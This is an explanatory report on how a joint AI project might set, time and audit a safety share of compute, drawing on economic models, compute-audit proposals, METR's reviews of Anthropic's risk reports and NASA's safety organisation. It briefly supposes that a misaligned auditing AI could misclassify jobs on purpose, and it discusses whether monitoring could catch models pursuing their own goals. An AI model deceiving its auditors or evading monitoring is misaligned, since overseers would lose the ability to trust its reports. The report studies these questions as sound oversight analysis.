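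Timing matters almost as much as size in the model. If the lab gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3 and 5 percent after that, the switch comes after about 12 of the 18 months on Gan's growth path. Customers lose no more than they would with a constant 14.8 percent share, but the risk is 52.1 percent instead of 57.7. Letting the share change at eleven points lowers the risk to 51 percent. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by about month 15, just before most of the danger arrives.

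There are two reasons to give safety a larger share early and cut it when the danger is about to peak. Knowledge protects only against what comes after it is gained, so knowledge gained in the last month protects against very little. A given share of compute is also worth less to customers early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

The second reason rests on the questionable assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than its number of chips. In the model, a 5 percent share contains four times as many chips after a year, but researchers learn no faster with it. If learning instead rose with the square root of the number of chips, compute growth would no longer favour spending early.

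Gan also assumes that lessons from weaker models remain fully valid for stronger ones. In a test where an early lesson loses half its protective value by the end, the risk at full speed rises to 87.4 percent, and a constant 14.5 percent safety share lowers it only to 77.1 percent.

Automated safety research gives another reason to wait. Gan finds that a lab should spend relatively more on safety later only if the productivity of each month of safety research grows by more than 5.5 percent a month, which would nearly double it in a year. That rate is a minimum, and the required rate rises as the danger approaches. Current AI progress could plausibly exceed it, since Claude's results on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code have improved far faster. But much safety research has no such clear score, so nobody knows whether the field as a whole is speeding up that quickly.

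Philanthropists face a related choice about when to spend money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues for spending more now, whereas earlier work had advised patient donors to invest first and spend later. A compute project has less reason to wait than a donor because it can't invest unused chip-hours.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

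Customers lose services whether the lab takes the compute from them or from capability research. If it takes compute from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period. If it takes compute from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that this research will no longer need once the period ends.

Suppose the lab already gives safety 14.8 percent and wants one more percentage point. Taking that point from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months and gives safety researchers a little more time before each new level. It lowers the total hazard 25 percent more than taking the point from customers would.

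How much customers lose when compute is reserved for safety depends on where the compute comes from and how much they could use once the lab finishes. Taking one percentage point of compute from customers reduces their services during takeoff by 1.3 percent. Taking it from capability research reduces those services by 2.1 percent if customers could otherwise have used all the freed chips as soon as the lab finished, and by 1.2 percent if they could not have used any. Customers therefore lose less by giving up the compute themselves if they can use more than about 64 percent of all compute after the lab finishes. Below that level, they lose less if it comes from capability research.

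By coincidence, the answer also changes when capability research starts with about 64 percent of compute. Above that level, capability research should give up some compute even if customers could use every freed chip. One percentage point of compute is a smaller fraction of a large research program, so losing it causes less delay.

Anthropic and OpenAI may fall on opposite sides of Gan's 64 percent threshold. Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. If research made up most of that 73 percent, Anthropic should, under Gan's rule, fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal work, so research alone may have been below 64 percent. OpenAI put only about half of its compute spending into research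 in 2025, so it would probably lose less by taking compute from its customers.

Two other assumptions could reverse the answer. If customers value each additional unit of service much less than the square-root rule implies, taking chips from them does more harm, and capability research should give up the chips instead. Estimates of how demand for AI responds to price suggest this is the case, though only in the short run. The second assumption is Gan's ε of one half, which is close to the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula, where compute speeds up progress only partly because people do the rest. If AI systems did all the research, more chips would also mean more researchers, and ε would approach 1. Cutting capability compute would then cause more delay. Above an ε of about 0.85, taking chips from customers does less harm than taking them from capability research, even if customers could use none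 of the freed chips.

At the 11.5 percent limit, letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, provided it can vary the shares over time. If customers may lose 69 percent of their services, cutting capability research too lowers the risk from 30 percent to 21 or 14.5 percent, depending on whether customers can use the freed chips. A project can therefore take the chips for a modest safety share from wherever it meets least resistance, but it has to slow capability research if it wants a very large share.

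### When safety work also speeds up capability

Gan tests how well one constant share, chosen in advance, performs in 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. In the ten versions without spillover, the chosen share leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant share for each version would. Founders could therefore fix a share before they know how productive safety research will be.

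Spillover increases the disadvantage of committing in advance. In the versions that include it, each chip used for safety advances capability as much as a fifth of a chip used for capability research. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up capability research by about 2 percent. This raises the risk only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could lower the risk by another 5.4 points. Customers would get better models sooner, so the regulator could take more compute for safety and still keep their losses within the limit.

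Knowing whether safety work advances capability is therefore more useful than knowing how productive that work is. A project could start with a constant safety share, measure this spillover, and then adjust both the share and a cap on capability research. Gan's figures depend on measuring the spillover accurately, which may be difficult in practice.

### What competition changes

The model assumes a single lab with no aims of its own, and a regulator that sets the shares, sees how the lab uses every chip and can enforce the rules. Competing companies don't fit these assumptions, and other economists have studied what happens when developers choose for themselves.

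*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. This supports merging labs, but the effect of giving each firm more resources depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on capability, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government project that put safety first could also lead private rivals to be more cautious.

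*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their compute to give capability research. Each gains from finishing first but considers only part of the danger its speed creates. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. If a common rule set the share of compute for capability research for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

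Forcing all three labs to spend 25 percent on safety without limiting their speed would lower the risk only to 53.6 percent. The common rule does much better because it almost stops capability research, which would get roughly 0.06 percent of compute. The labs in this version ignore what customers lose by waiting, so no real project is likely to go that slowly. Still, in these models most of the benefit of ending a race comes from moving more slowly, and a larger safety share without a slowdown achieves much less.

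The two papers differ on how much one cautious developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and a co-author told UChicago News that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and they might not slow down at all if the prize were of a different kind. A joint project that leaves out strong competitors should not count on them to slow down with it.

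Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider who should get cheap compute. In their model, developers split the compute they buy between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

The developer with the best performance is most likely to win, and stronger systems are harder to make safe when θ is high. When all developers are alike, cheaper compute makes them safer only if θ is less than α/β, because otherwise they use it mainly to race.

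Giving one developer very cheap compute makes its rivals practically unable to compete, so it can stop worrying about them and spend heavily on safety. With a large enough subsidy, the chance of disaster approaches zero, but a smaller subsidy can make things worse by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them in general.

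This is the best theoretical case for expecting a dominant joint project to choose a larger safety share on its own, but it holds only if developers want performance just to win. A government that wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake would still use some of its advantage to go faster. The case is also weaker for a project that starts behind. With about a billion euros and much larger American rivals, the European Future AI Initiative looks more like a developer with a small subsidy than one that nobody can challenge.

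### Applying the results to a joint project

Forethought's consortium would sell access to its models, so it could use Gan's method almost directly. Its founders would decide how much it could cut service to members and customers, and that would limit the safety share. MAGIC would have few users at first, so it could give safety any chips those users did not need. It would have to take the rest of the safety share from capability research, so its members would wait longer for scientific discoveries and other benefits.

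Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much a larger safety share would delay a project. Suppose a project spends 95 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety, and faces an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk. Shifting compute from capability research to raise safety's share to 30 percent would delay the finish by a little under two months and cut the risk to about 36 percent. This assumes that safety researchers could make good use of six times as many chips, which is doubtful if the division's staff doesn't grow.

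The lack of staff also conflicts with the advice to spend early. In the model, which does not include researchers, a lab can give safety a third of its compute on the first day and use it well. A new project would have its smallest safety teams at that point. But the takeoff period starts only when AI can do all the coding, so a project founded before then could raise the share in steps as it recruits, and safety would have its largest share when takeoff begins. Only one of Gan's two reasons for spending early, that knowledge protects against later dangers, would apply to a project without customers.

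Gan also caps the delay to any stage of capability at 12 months, because a rival might need about a year to catch up. Removing this cap would not change the main results. None of the policies with a known safety technology delays any stage by more than 5.5 months, because customers' losses reach their limit first. If a worldwide ban removed all rivals, the founders would still need to decide how long members should wait for the benefits of AI.

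The deadline matters more if a rival remains. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's advances. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed.

If both countries race at full speed, the combined risk is 80 percent. If the follower keeps racing but the leader gives 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the split the AI Futures Project proposed, the risk falls to 41 percent. Cutting the leader's capability research to 2.5 percent while leaving safety at 5 percent lowers the risk to 57 percent. When a rival limits how far a project can slow down, a large safety share therefore reduces risk more than slowing down further.

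In the same model, capping risk month by month can make a race more dangerous, although the AI Futures Project prefers such rules in the long term. The cap lowers the leader's own risk to 65 percent if the follower is ignored, but raises the combined risk to 97 percent when the follower is racing. This is because the cap slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up and its systems are very capable and poorly controlled. These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes.

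A joint project could also offer a rival a mutual pause. Such an agreement becomes harder to keep over time, because both countries gain chips even while their models stay the same. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that started cheating after two years would need less than six. In Gan's example, both countries find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months.

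If both countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check that they do, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. The extra research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. Gan made up the values that the two countries place on survival and control, and the dates depend heavily on them. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's example, the agreement would hold only from about month 6 to month 10, even at the original monitoring cost.

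## How could anyone tell whether the compute went to safety?

Inspectors can check a promised amount of safety research only if the parties agree on what counts as safety research. Counting chip-hours is relatively easy. Two researchers can know everything about a computing job and still disagree about whether it made AI safer or more capable, because it may well have done both.

### One experiment, two effects

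Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), because people often can't write down what they want from an AI system as a formula. Jan Leike, who later helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, was a coauthor.

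Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, the feedback training took less than 2 percent of the compute used in GPT-3's original training. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way.

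An auditor in 2017 who judged the work by the researchers' purpose would have counted it as safety, but managers can easily abuse a definition based on purpose. A definition based on effects requires a forecast, and in this case the auditor would have had to foresee ChatGPT.

### Two definitions from November 2026

Dean and Larsen classify work by its effects, so anything with a positive effect on capability counts as capability research. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of these. They admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute to advance capability a lot.

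Westover and Sheffield start from the simplest rule, which is to count everything an AI company does as capability work, and then consider exemptions. Exempting narrow safety work lets a company spend its remaining compute on safety, and exempting outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They also exempt narrow product development. If auditors found the boundaries too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would drop the exemption for safety work, product development, or both.

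Experts should be able to agree on which of these categories an activity belongs in even when they disagree about how much it helps capability. Westover and Sheffield worry little about how auditors classify jobs that use very little compute, since a mistake would barely change the total.

The table applies both definitions to three invented projects in a safety division.

| Project | Chip-hours | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
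|---|---|---|---|
| A detector that reads a finished model's internal activity and flags lies | 100,000 | Not capability | Probably exempt, as narrow safety work |
| Extra training that teaches the next model to give sound ethical advice | 300,000 | Depends on whether the model also becomes more able | Probably capability, because the case is doubtful |
| An AI research assistant for the safety team | 600,000 | Capability | Capability |

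If auditors went by purpose, all one million chip-hours would count as safety research. Dean and Larsen's definition would count 100,000 or 400,000, and Westover and Sheffield's would probably count 100,000. A division with 10 percent of the project's research compute could therefore have a safety share of 10, 4 or 1 percent. The detector could also change category if engineers later used it to grade answers during training.

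Both definitions suit a cap on capability research, where the main danger is that managers disguise capability work as something else. But if safety work that also improves capability earns no credit towards a floor for safety research, managers have a reason to choose projects that don't affect capability, even if others are more valuable. Much automated safety research would earn no credit either, because an AI system that can run alignment experiments can usually run capability experiments too.

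A joint project with both a cap and a floor could report mixed work separately. Suppose 75 percent of its research compute goes to capability alone, 15 percent to mixed work and 10 percent to safety alone. Mixed work would count towards the cap but not the floor, or the founders could give it partial credit towards the floor. Readers would know that the safety share lies between 10 and 25 percent. However, auditors would have to draw two boundaries instead of one.

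### Why test scores don't settle the question

Auditors can't reliably avoid these judgements by checking whether models score better on safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of many language models a single capability score based on its results on standard tests, then measured how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could improve its safety results just by training a larger model. Some did not, and more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where ignorance counts as safe.

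The paper recommends that researchers report how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability and build benchmarks that measure something separate from capability. Those benchmarks still don't show where a project's compute went. Broader audits and hidden tests, like those Kutasov's and Chen's teams used, help show whether a method makes models behave better, but they don't measure how much the same work helped capability researchers. The November proposals therefore classify the jobs themselves.

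### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen's audit begins with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, the company also records the owner, the code and the data. For models that serve customers, it also records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text is later used for training. It keeps the conversations too, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

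The links between jobs may be the most useful part of these records. If an AI agent starts a training run, the run's entry points to the agent, and the agent's entry points to the jobs it launched. Each monitoring job's entry points to the work it monitors. An auditor could follow these links from a project labelled as safety research to a training run that used its results. Lifland argues that auditors need such records for other rules too. Under a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, for example, they would have to know that nobody was using the new model for capability research on any of the company's chips.

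The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the hours an Nvidia H100 chip would need for the same work. The conversion can change safety's share a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 100,000 hours on H100s while capability researchers use 100,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety's share is half in raw hours, 29 percent if the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast, and 20 percent if it is four times as fast. A chip's speed advantage differs between training and running models, so the company could choose whichever conversion ratio suited it. Dean and Larsen want it to publish the ratios.

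AI systems and people next sort the jobs into categories, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, machines under repair and new racks that engineers have not switched on. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of all compute, % |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4 |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4 |
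| Serving customers | 19 |
| Serving customers whose data the company then trains on | 2 |
| Idle | 7 |

Managers could meet a safety floor by reserving chips for the safety division and then leaving them idle. The founders should therefore count toward the floor only the chip-hours that safety jobs use, and report reserved but idle time alongside them.

The company would publish these figures about every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random with each project's odds proportional to the compute it used. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest starting by including the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires from large AI developers, and later moving it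 to financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties. A chief executive who had to sign such figures would have good reason to check them internally.

The random draw can detect even a small diversion of compute. If 5 percent of the supposedly harmless compute went to capability work, a draw of 30 projects would include at least one disguised project 79 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Splitting a large project into small ones would not help the company, because the odds depend on total compute. But readers have to recognise the disguise from a short description. If they did so one time in five, the chance of catching anything in a single report would fall to 26 percent. Over a year's reports, the chance would approach certainty if each draw gave readers a fresh opportunity, but they may miss the same disguise every time.

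### Errors and loopholes

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic audit could verify a slowdown at a company with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even at such a company. They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

An error of six percentage points of total compute would be tolerable for a cap. A company that reported 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, which is still far below 64. But the same error could be larger than a small safety share. The example company reports 4 percent for research with little effect on capability, and the true figure could be zero. The error would be about a quarter of a 25 percent floor and a larger fraction of a lower one, so a low floor would be harder to enforce.

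Lifland divides the auditors' work into checking that the compute they can see matches the company's claims, and checking that there is no other compute. Hidden compute could include chips missing from the log or capacity that a partner rents elsewhere. A company could also pay an outside firm to generate training data, so that none of that work ran on its own machines. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

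Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, because both can happen without an outright lie. A team under pressure to meet a target will tend to describe borderline work in whatever way helps meet it. Dean and Larsen would make each company state explicitly that it is doing neither. They acknowledge that executives might lie anyway, or that a group of employees might hide work from the executives.

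Auditors could detect some of this by measuring the models themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its main phase of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in November 2026 and proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's figures. If a project reported cutting capability research by two thirds but its loss kept falling as fast as before, even after allowing for any growth in total compute, auditors would have reason to look for hidden or misfiled work.

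A steady loss would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the measure misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Developers can also manipulate it, as *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and is therefore bad at predicting ordinary text.

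### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project thinks regulators will find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more than regulators do and most projects will mix the two. Its August plan would therefore make companies publish whatever they do with their safety compute, an idea it credits to the researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose a company used $10 million of that compute to find a training method that would be worth $30 million if it stayed secret. Once the company published the method, its rivals could use it too, so the company would have spent the $10 million and kept little of the advantage.

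Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work. They would need access to the full records, but they could avoid most arguments about an experiment's purpose. Outsiders reading the results could also spot the worst abuses.

Requiring publication makes some safety research less useful. Researchers learn most from experiments on the newest models with the company's real training code, and a company that had to publish everything would keep that code from them. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some kinds of code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, with prior approval. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for further exceptions, and the auditor would make sure that any capability gains were still made public.

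Publication deters a project from spending safety compute on capability only if rivals could use the results, and a centralized project might have no rivals. MAGIC would come with a worldwide ban on other frontier training, so it could publish a new capability method without losing any advantage, because nobody else could lawfully use it. It would also have a good safety reason to keep the method secret, since anyone secretly breaking the ban could use it. Publication would therefore do little to deter MAGIC's managers.

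If China stayed out, Forethought's consortium would still have rivals, so it would lose something by publishing. Its members would probably press for exceptions to avoid helping those rivals, and each exception would make it easier to hide capability work. The European Future AI Initiative will start well behind the American companies, which may already know most of what it discovers. The rule best suits a leading company with close competitors, which would have more to lose by publishing than the initiative would.

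A project without rivals would need another way to deter capability work disguised as safety work. The AI Futures Project's alternative, in which auditors estimate the spillover and adjust the safety floor, does not depend on rivals. A joint project could also subtract the spillover from the capability teams' compute. If 25 points of safety compute had advanced capability as much as 5 points of capability compute, those teams would get 5 points less in the next period. Managers would then gain nothing by hiding capability work in the safety division, provided the auditors' estimates were roughly right.

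### What one shared cluster changes

A centralized project would be easier to audit in some respects than several companies. All its jobs could go through one scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, and each request would already have to specify who is asking and for how many chips. The project could require staff to label each job before it starts, so that they couldn't choose the more convenient category after seeing the results. It would also use a single set of categories and conversion ratios.

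Auditors would still have to compare the log with the number of chips. In the earlier example of a project with 400,000 chips, 7 percent idle time is 245 million chip-hours a year, enough to retrain a frontier model twice. Physical measurements could confirm that supposedly idle chips were idle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters that detect tampering and monitors that measure traffic between chips. Engineers could add both to existing machines. Neither shows a computation's purpose, so auditors could use them to detect a secret training run but not to distinguish a safety experiment from a capability experiment of the same size.

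A single log is also easier to falsify than the records of many companies and cloud providers, because whoever runs the scheduler controls all of it. The UN brief suggests audit trails that use cryptography to make changes hard to hide. A joint project could also send each member government a sealed copy of every entry as the scheduler writes it. Merging the leading laboratories would still leave many chips outside the project, and staff could use those.

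Finding independent auditors would be harder. The AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors for a US firm, but a project that had absorbed the other companies could not use them. Most people who understand frontier training would work for the project or hope to work for it later, and the governments that normally appoint auditors would own the project.

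Member states that distrust each other could provide some of the missing independence by sending their own inspectors. This is an advantage over a purely national project, but it doesn't help with anything all the members want to hide. The members would also have to agree on who may inspect, which the AI Futures Project expects to be much harder for the United States and China than for the US government alone.

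The UN brief describes hardware that verifies computations automatically as especially attractive when there is no third party that everyone trusts. Experts disagree about whether it would work between rival states. The most optimistic think they could have it ready for mass production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The brief also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. A joint project could run its own data centres that way from the start.

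AI systems could do some of the inspecting. The AI Futures Project points out that an auditor can shut down an AI system and wipe its memory after it has read secret code, which would make governments and companies more willing to let it read everything. But in a project with a monopoly, the auditing system would probably be one of the project's own models. It might share the blind spots of the models whose work it classified, and if it were misaligned, it could misclassify jobs on purpose.

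### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn with different levels of access, although none was a compute audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. An important step was that the models probably couldn't act on such goals without the company noticing.

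In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

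The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

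By reading one internal document, the reviewers could therefore find gaps in an argument and notice a difference between the public and private evidence, but they could not tell whether the document was complete. If they had received a compute disclosure on the same terms, they could have judged whether its categories made sense, but they could not have found a training run missing from the log.

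METR had more access for other reviews. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report from February 2026, used some non-public material and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The extra data let METR question a specific judgement by the company as well as the reasoning in a document.

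Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. A joint project's auditors would need at least that right, because governments would classify much of the log as secret. They would also need the original job records, the chip inventory, permission to interview staff, and a guarantee that the project's managers couldn't veto what the auditors published.

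Auditors can at least count chip-hours. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects outside judgements of whether a powerful model is safe to be unprincipled and controversial, because nobody yet knows what a convincing argument for safety would look like. Under pressure to let development continue, auditors might approve dangerous work. An auditor deciding whether an experiment counts as safety research would face similar pressure, but could still establish how many chips it used and who ran it.

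### Staff time

The job log contains only indirect evidence about staff. Because each research job has an owner, an auditor could count the people who ran safety experiments in a given two-week period. The count would miss theorists, who need few chips, and anyone who spent that time designing tests or reading results. It would also miss safety researchers who were helping a capability team with its code.

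Headcounts can leave out a lot of the work that staff do for other divisions. Suppose 200 of a project's 1,000 researchers belong to the safety division, and each spends one day a week on capability work. The division still has 20 percent of the staff, but safety gets only 16 percent of the project's research time. Engineers on loan from capability teams would raise safety's share, and a headcount would leave that out too.

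The project could ask researchers to record their time by project, using the same categories as the job log. People fill in timesheets carelessly and know which answers their managers want, so the records need checking. In the United States, the Defense Contract Audit Agency makes unannounced visits to contractors to check that employees are doing the work on their timesheets. Auditors of an AI project could make unannounced visits to a random sample of staff each month and compare their answers with the code they had written and the jobs they had launched. Confidential interviews would help too. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties for lying.

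AI researchers are easier to track than human ones, since they run on the project's chips and the log records which agent started each experiment. As they take over more of the work, the log will cover a growing part of the project's labour. It will not show how many hours people spend checking the AI systems' output, so the project would still need timesheets for human reviewers.

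## Should safety have its own directorate or sit inside the technical teams?

Even if auditors confirm that 20 percent of a project's research staff work on safety, the founders still have to decide whom those people report to. The founders could put all the safety staff in a separate directorate or place them in the teams that design and train the models.

The two arrangements differ in who pays the safety staff, who hires and promotes them, who can stop work, and who sees the technical detail first. Staff in a separate directorate have their own budget, colleagues and chain of command, which the main program cannot draw on or overrule. Embedded staff work inside the technical teams and answer to those teams' managers. They usually learn of problems early, but their pay and promotion depend on people with deadlines to meet. Spaceflight, submarine and airliner programs have faced this choice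 for much longer than AI projects have, and official inquiries have described their experience in detail.

### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". On the evening before the launch, Marshall, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, held a teleconference with Thiokol, the company that made them. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. Thiokol's engineers, who were closest to the hardware, knew about the danger and advised against launching in such cold weather. They had no power to stop the launch, and their managers overruled them.

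NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a headquarters staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25 percent of their time and the other for 10 percent. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware, and the safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew. Inspectors found O-ring damage in the boosters' main joints on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next 16. Nobody analysed the trend, though Marshall's head of quality told the commission that it was obvious once someone assembled the data.

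The commission wanted a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head never got direct authority, and safety staff in the field still depended on other programs and centres for funding. Congress's auditors had warned in 1990 that the field safety offices got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw, and thirteen years later NASA still had not centralised it.

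In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia board found that shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so the program's budget limited how much safety it could buy, and the safety experts' jobs depended on their customer. The shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. An official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles spanning the centre, the program and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers refused, leaving the engineers to prove without them that the crew was in danger. The safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent.

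NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that their work was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design, and that in meetings the people they had to challenge almost always had more information and better analysis. Paying the safety staff from headquarters would have made them freer to object, but it would not have given them the technical knowledge to identify problems.

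The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. Only this authority could waive a standard, which mattered because the program had waivers for about three quarters of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as telling Congress that cost and schedule pressures would return within 18 months, and that NASA should not rely on managers to step in when they did.

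### What NASA built and then changed

In 2004 NASA appointed Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help set up the technical authority, SpaceNews reported. Cantrell had earlier briefed the Columbia board on the Navy's submarine safety program. The chief engineer gave senior specialists personal authority as "technical warrant holders". Three covered the shuttle's main systems, a fourth the International Space Station, and others engineering disciplines across the agency. Their funding came from a headquarters pool, and they did not report to program managers. They had the same rank as those managers on questions of human safety, and disputes went to headquarters.

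NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the design. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated the design 200 times, varying the inputs by up to 30 percent either way. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority succeeded quickly and then declined slowly, because people began to think safety was solved and moved resources elsewhere. In the rest, it rose briefly and then collapsed. Accidents then brought more money for safety, but the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it well. The inputs came from the researchers' interviews, reading and judgement, so the 75 percent does not predict how often such a unit would succeed.

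The simulation also showed that the authority was not fully independent. Warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who gathered information for them while also working on the projects. These agents produced much of the analysis behind the warrant holders' decisions, but they were still under the projects' schedule and budget pressure. To detect decline early, Dulac and colleagues suggested monitoring whether the authority could keep recruiting the best people, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. A centralized project could track this by counting how many strong capability researchers apply to join its safety division and how many safety researchers leave.

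NASA began to replace the warrant holders in 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. It gave their authority to the field centres' existing engineering departments and to the chief engineers of individual projects, who answered to the centre directors rather than to program managers. For each flight, the technical authority then had to certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager had to certify that the program had met them, and the safety office had to certify that the manager had complied.

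The new arrangement put the power to set and waive requirements closer to the daily work, but programs do not fund the technical authorities, and projects "don't check their own work" (NASA, 2013). According to NASA training slides, a safety lead whom the project pays may support the process but does not hold the authority. NASA also set up a central engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), the agency still had separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine 15 years after the Columbia accident.

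The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

### Submarines and military rockets

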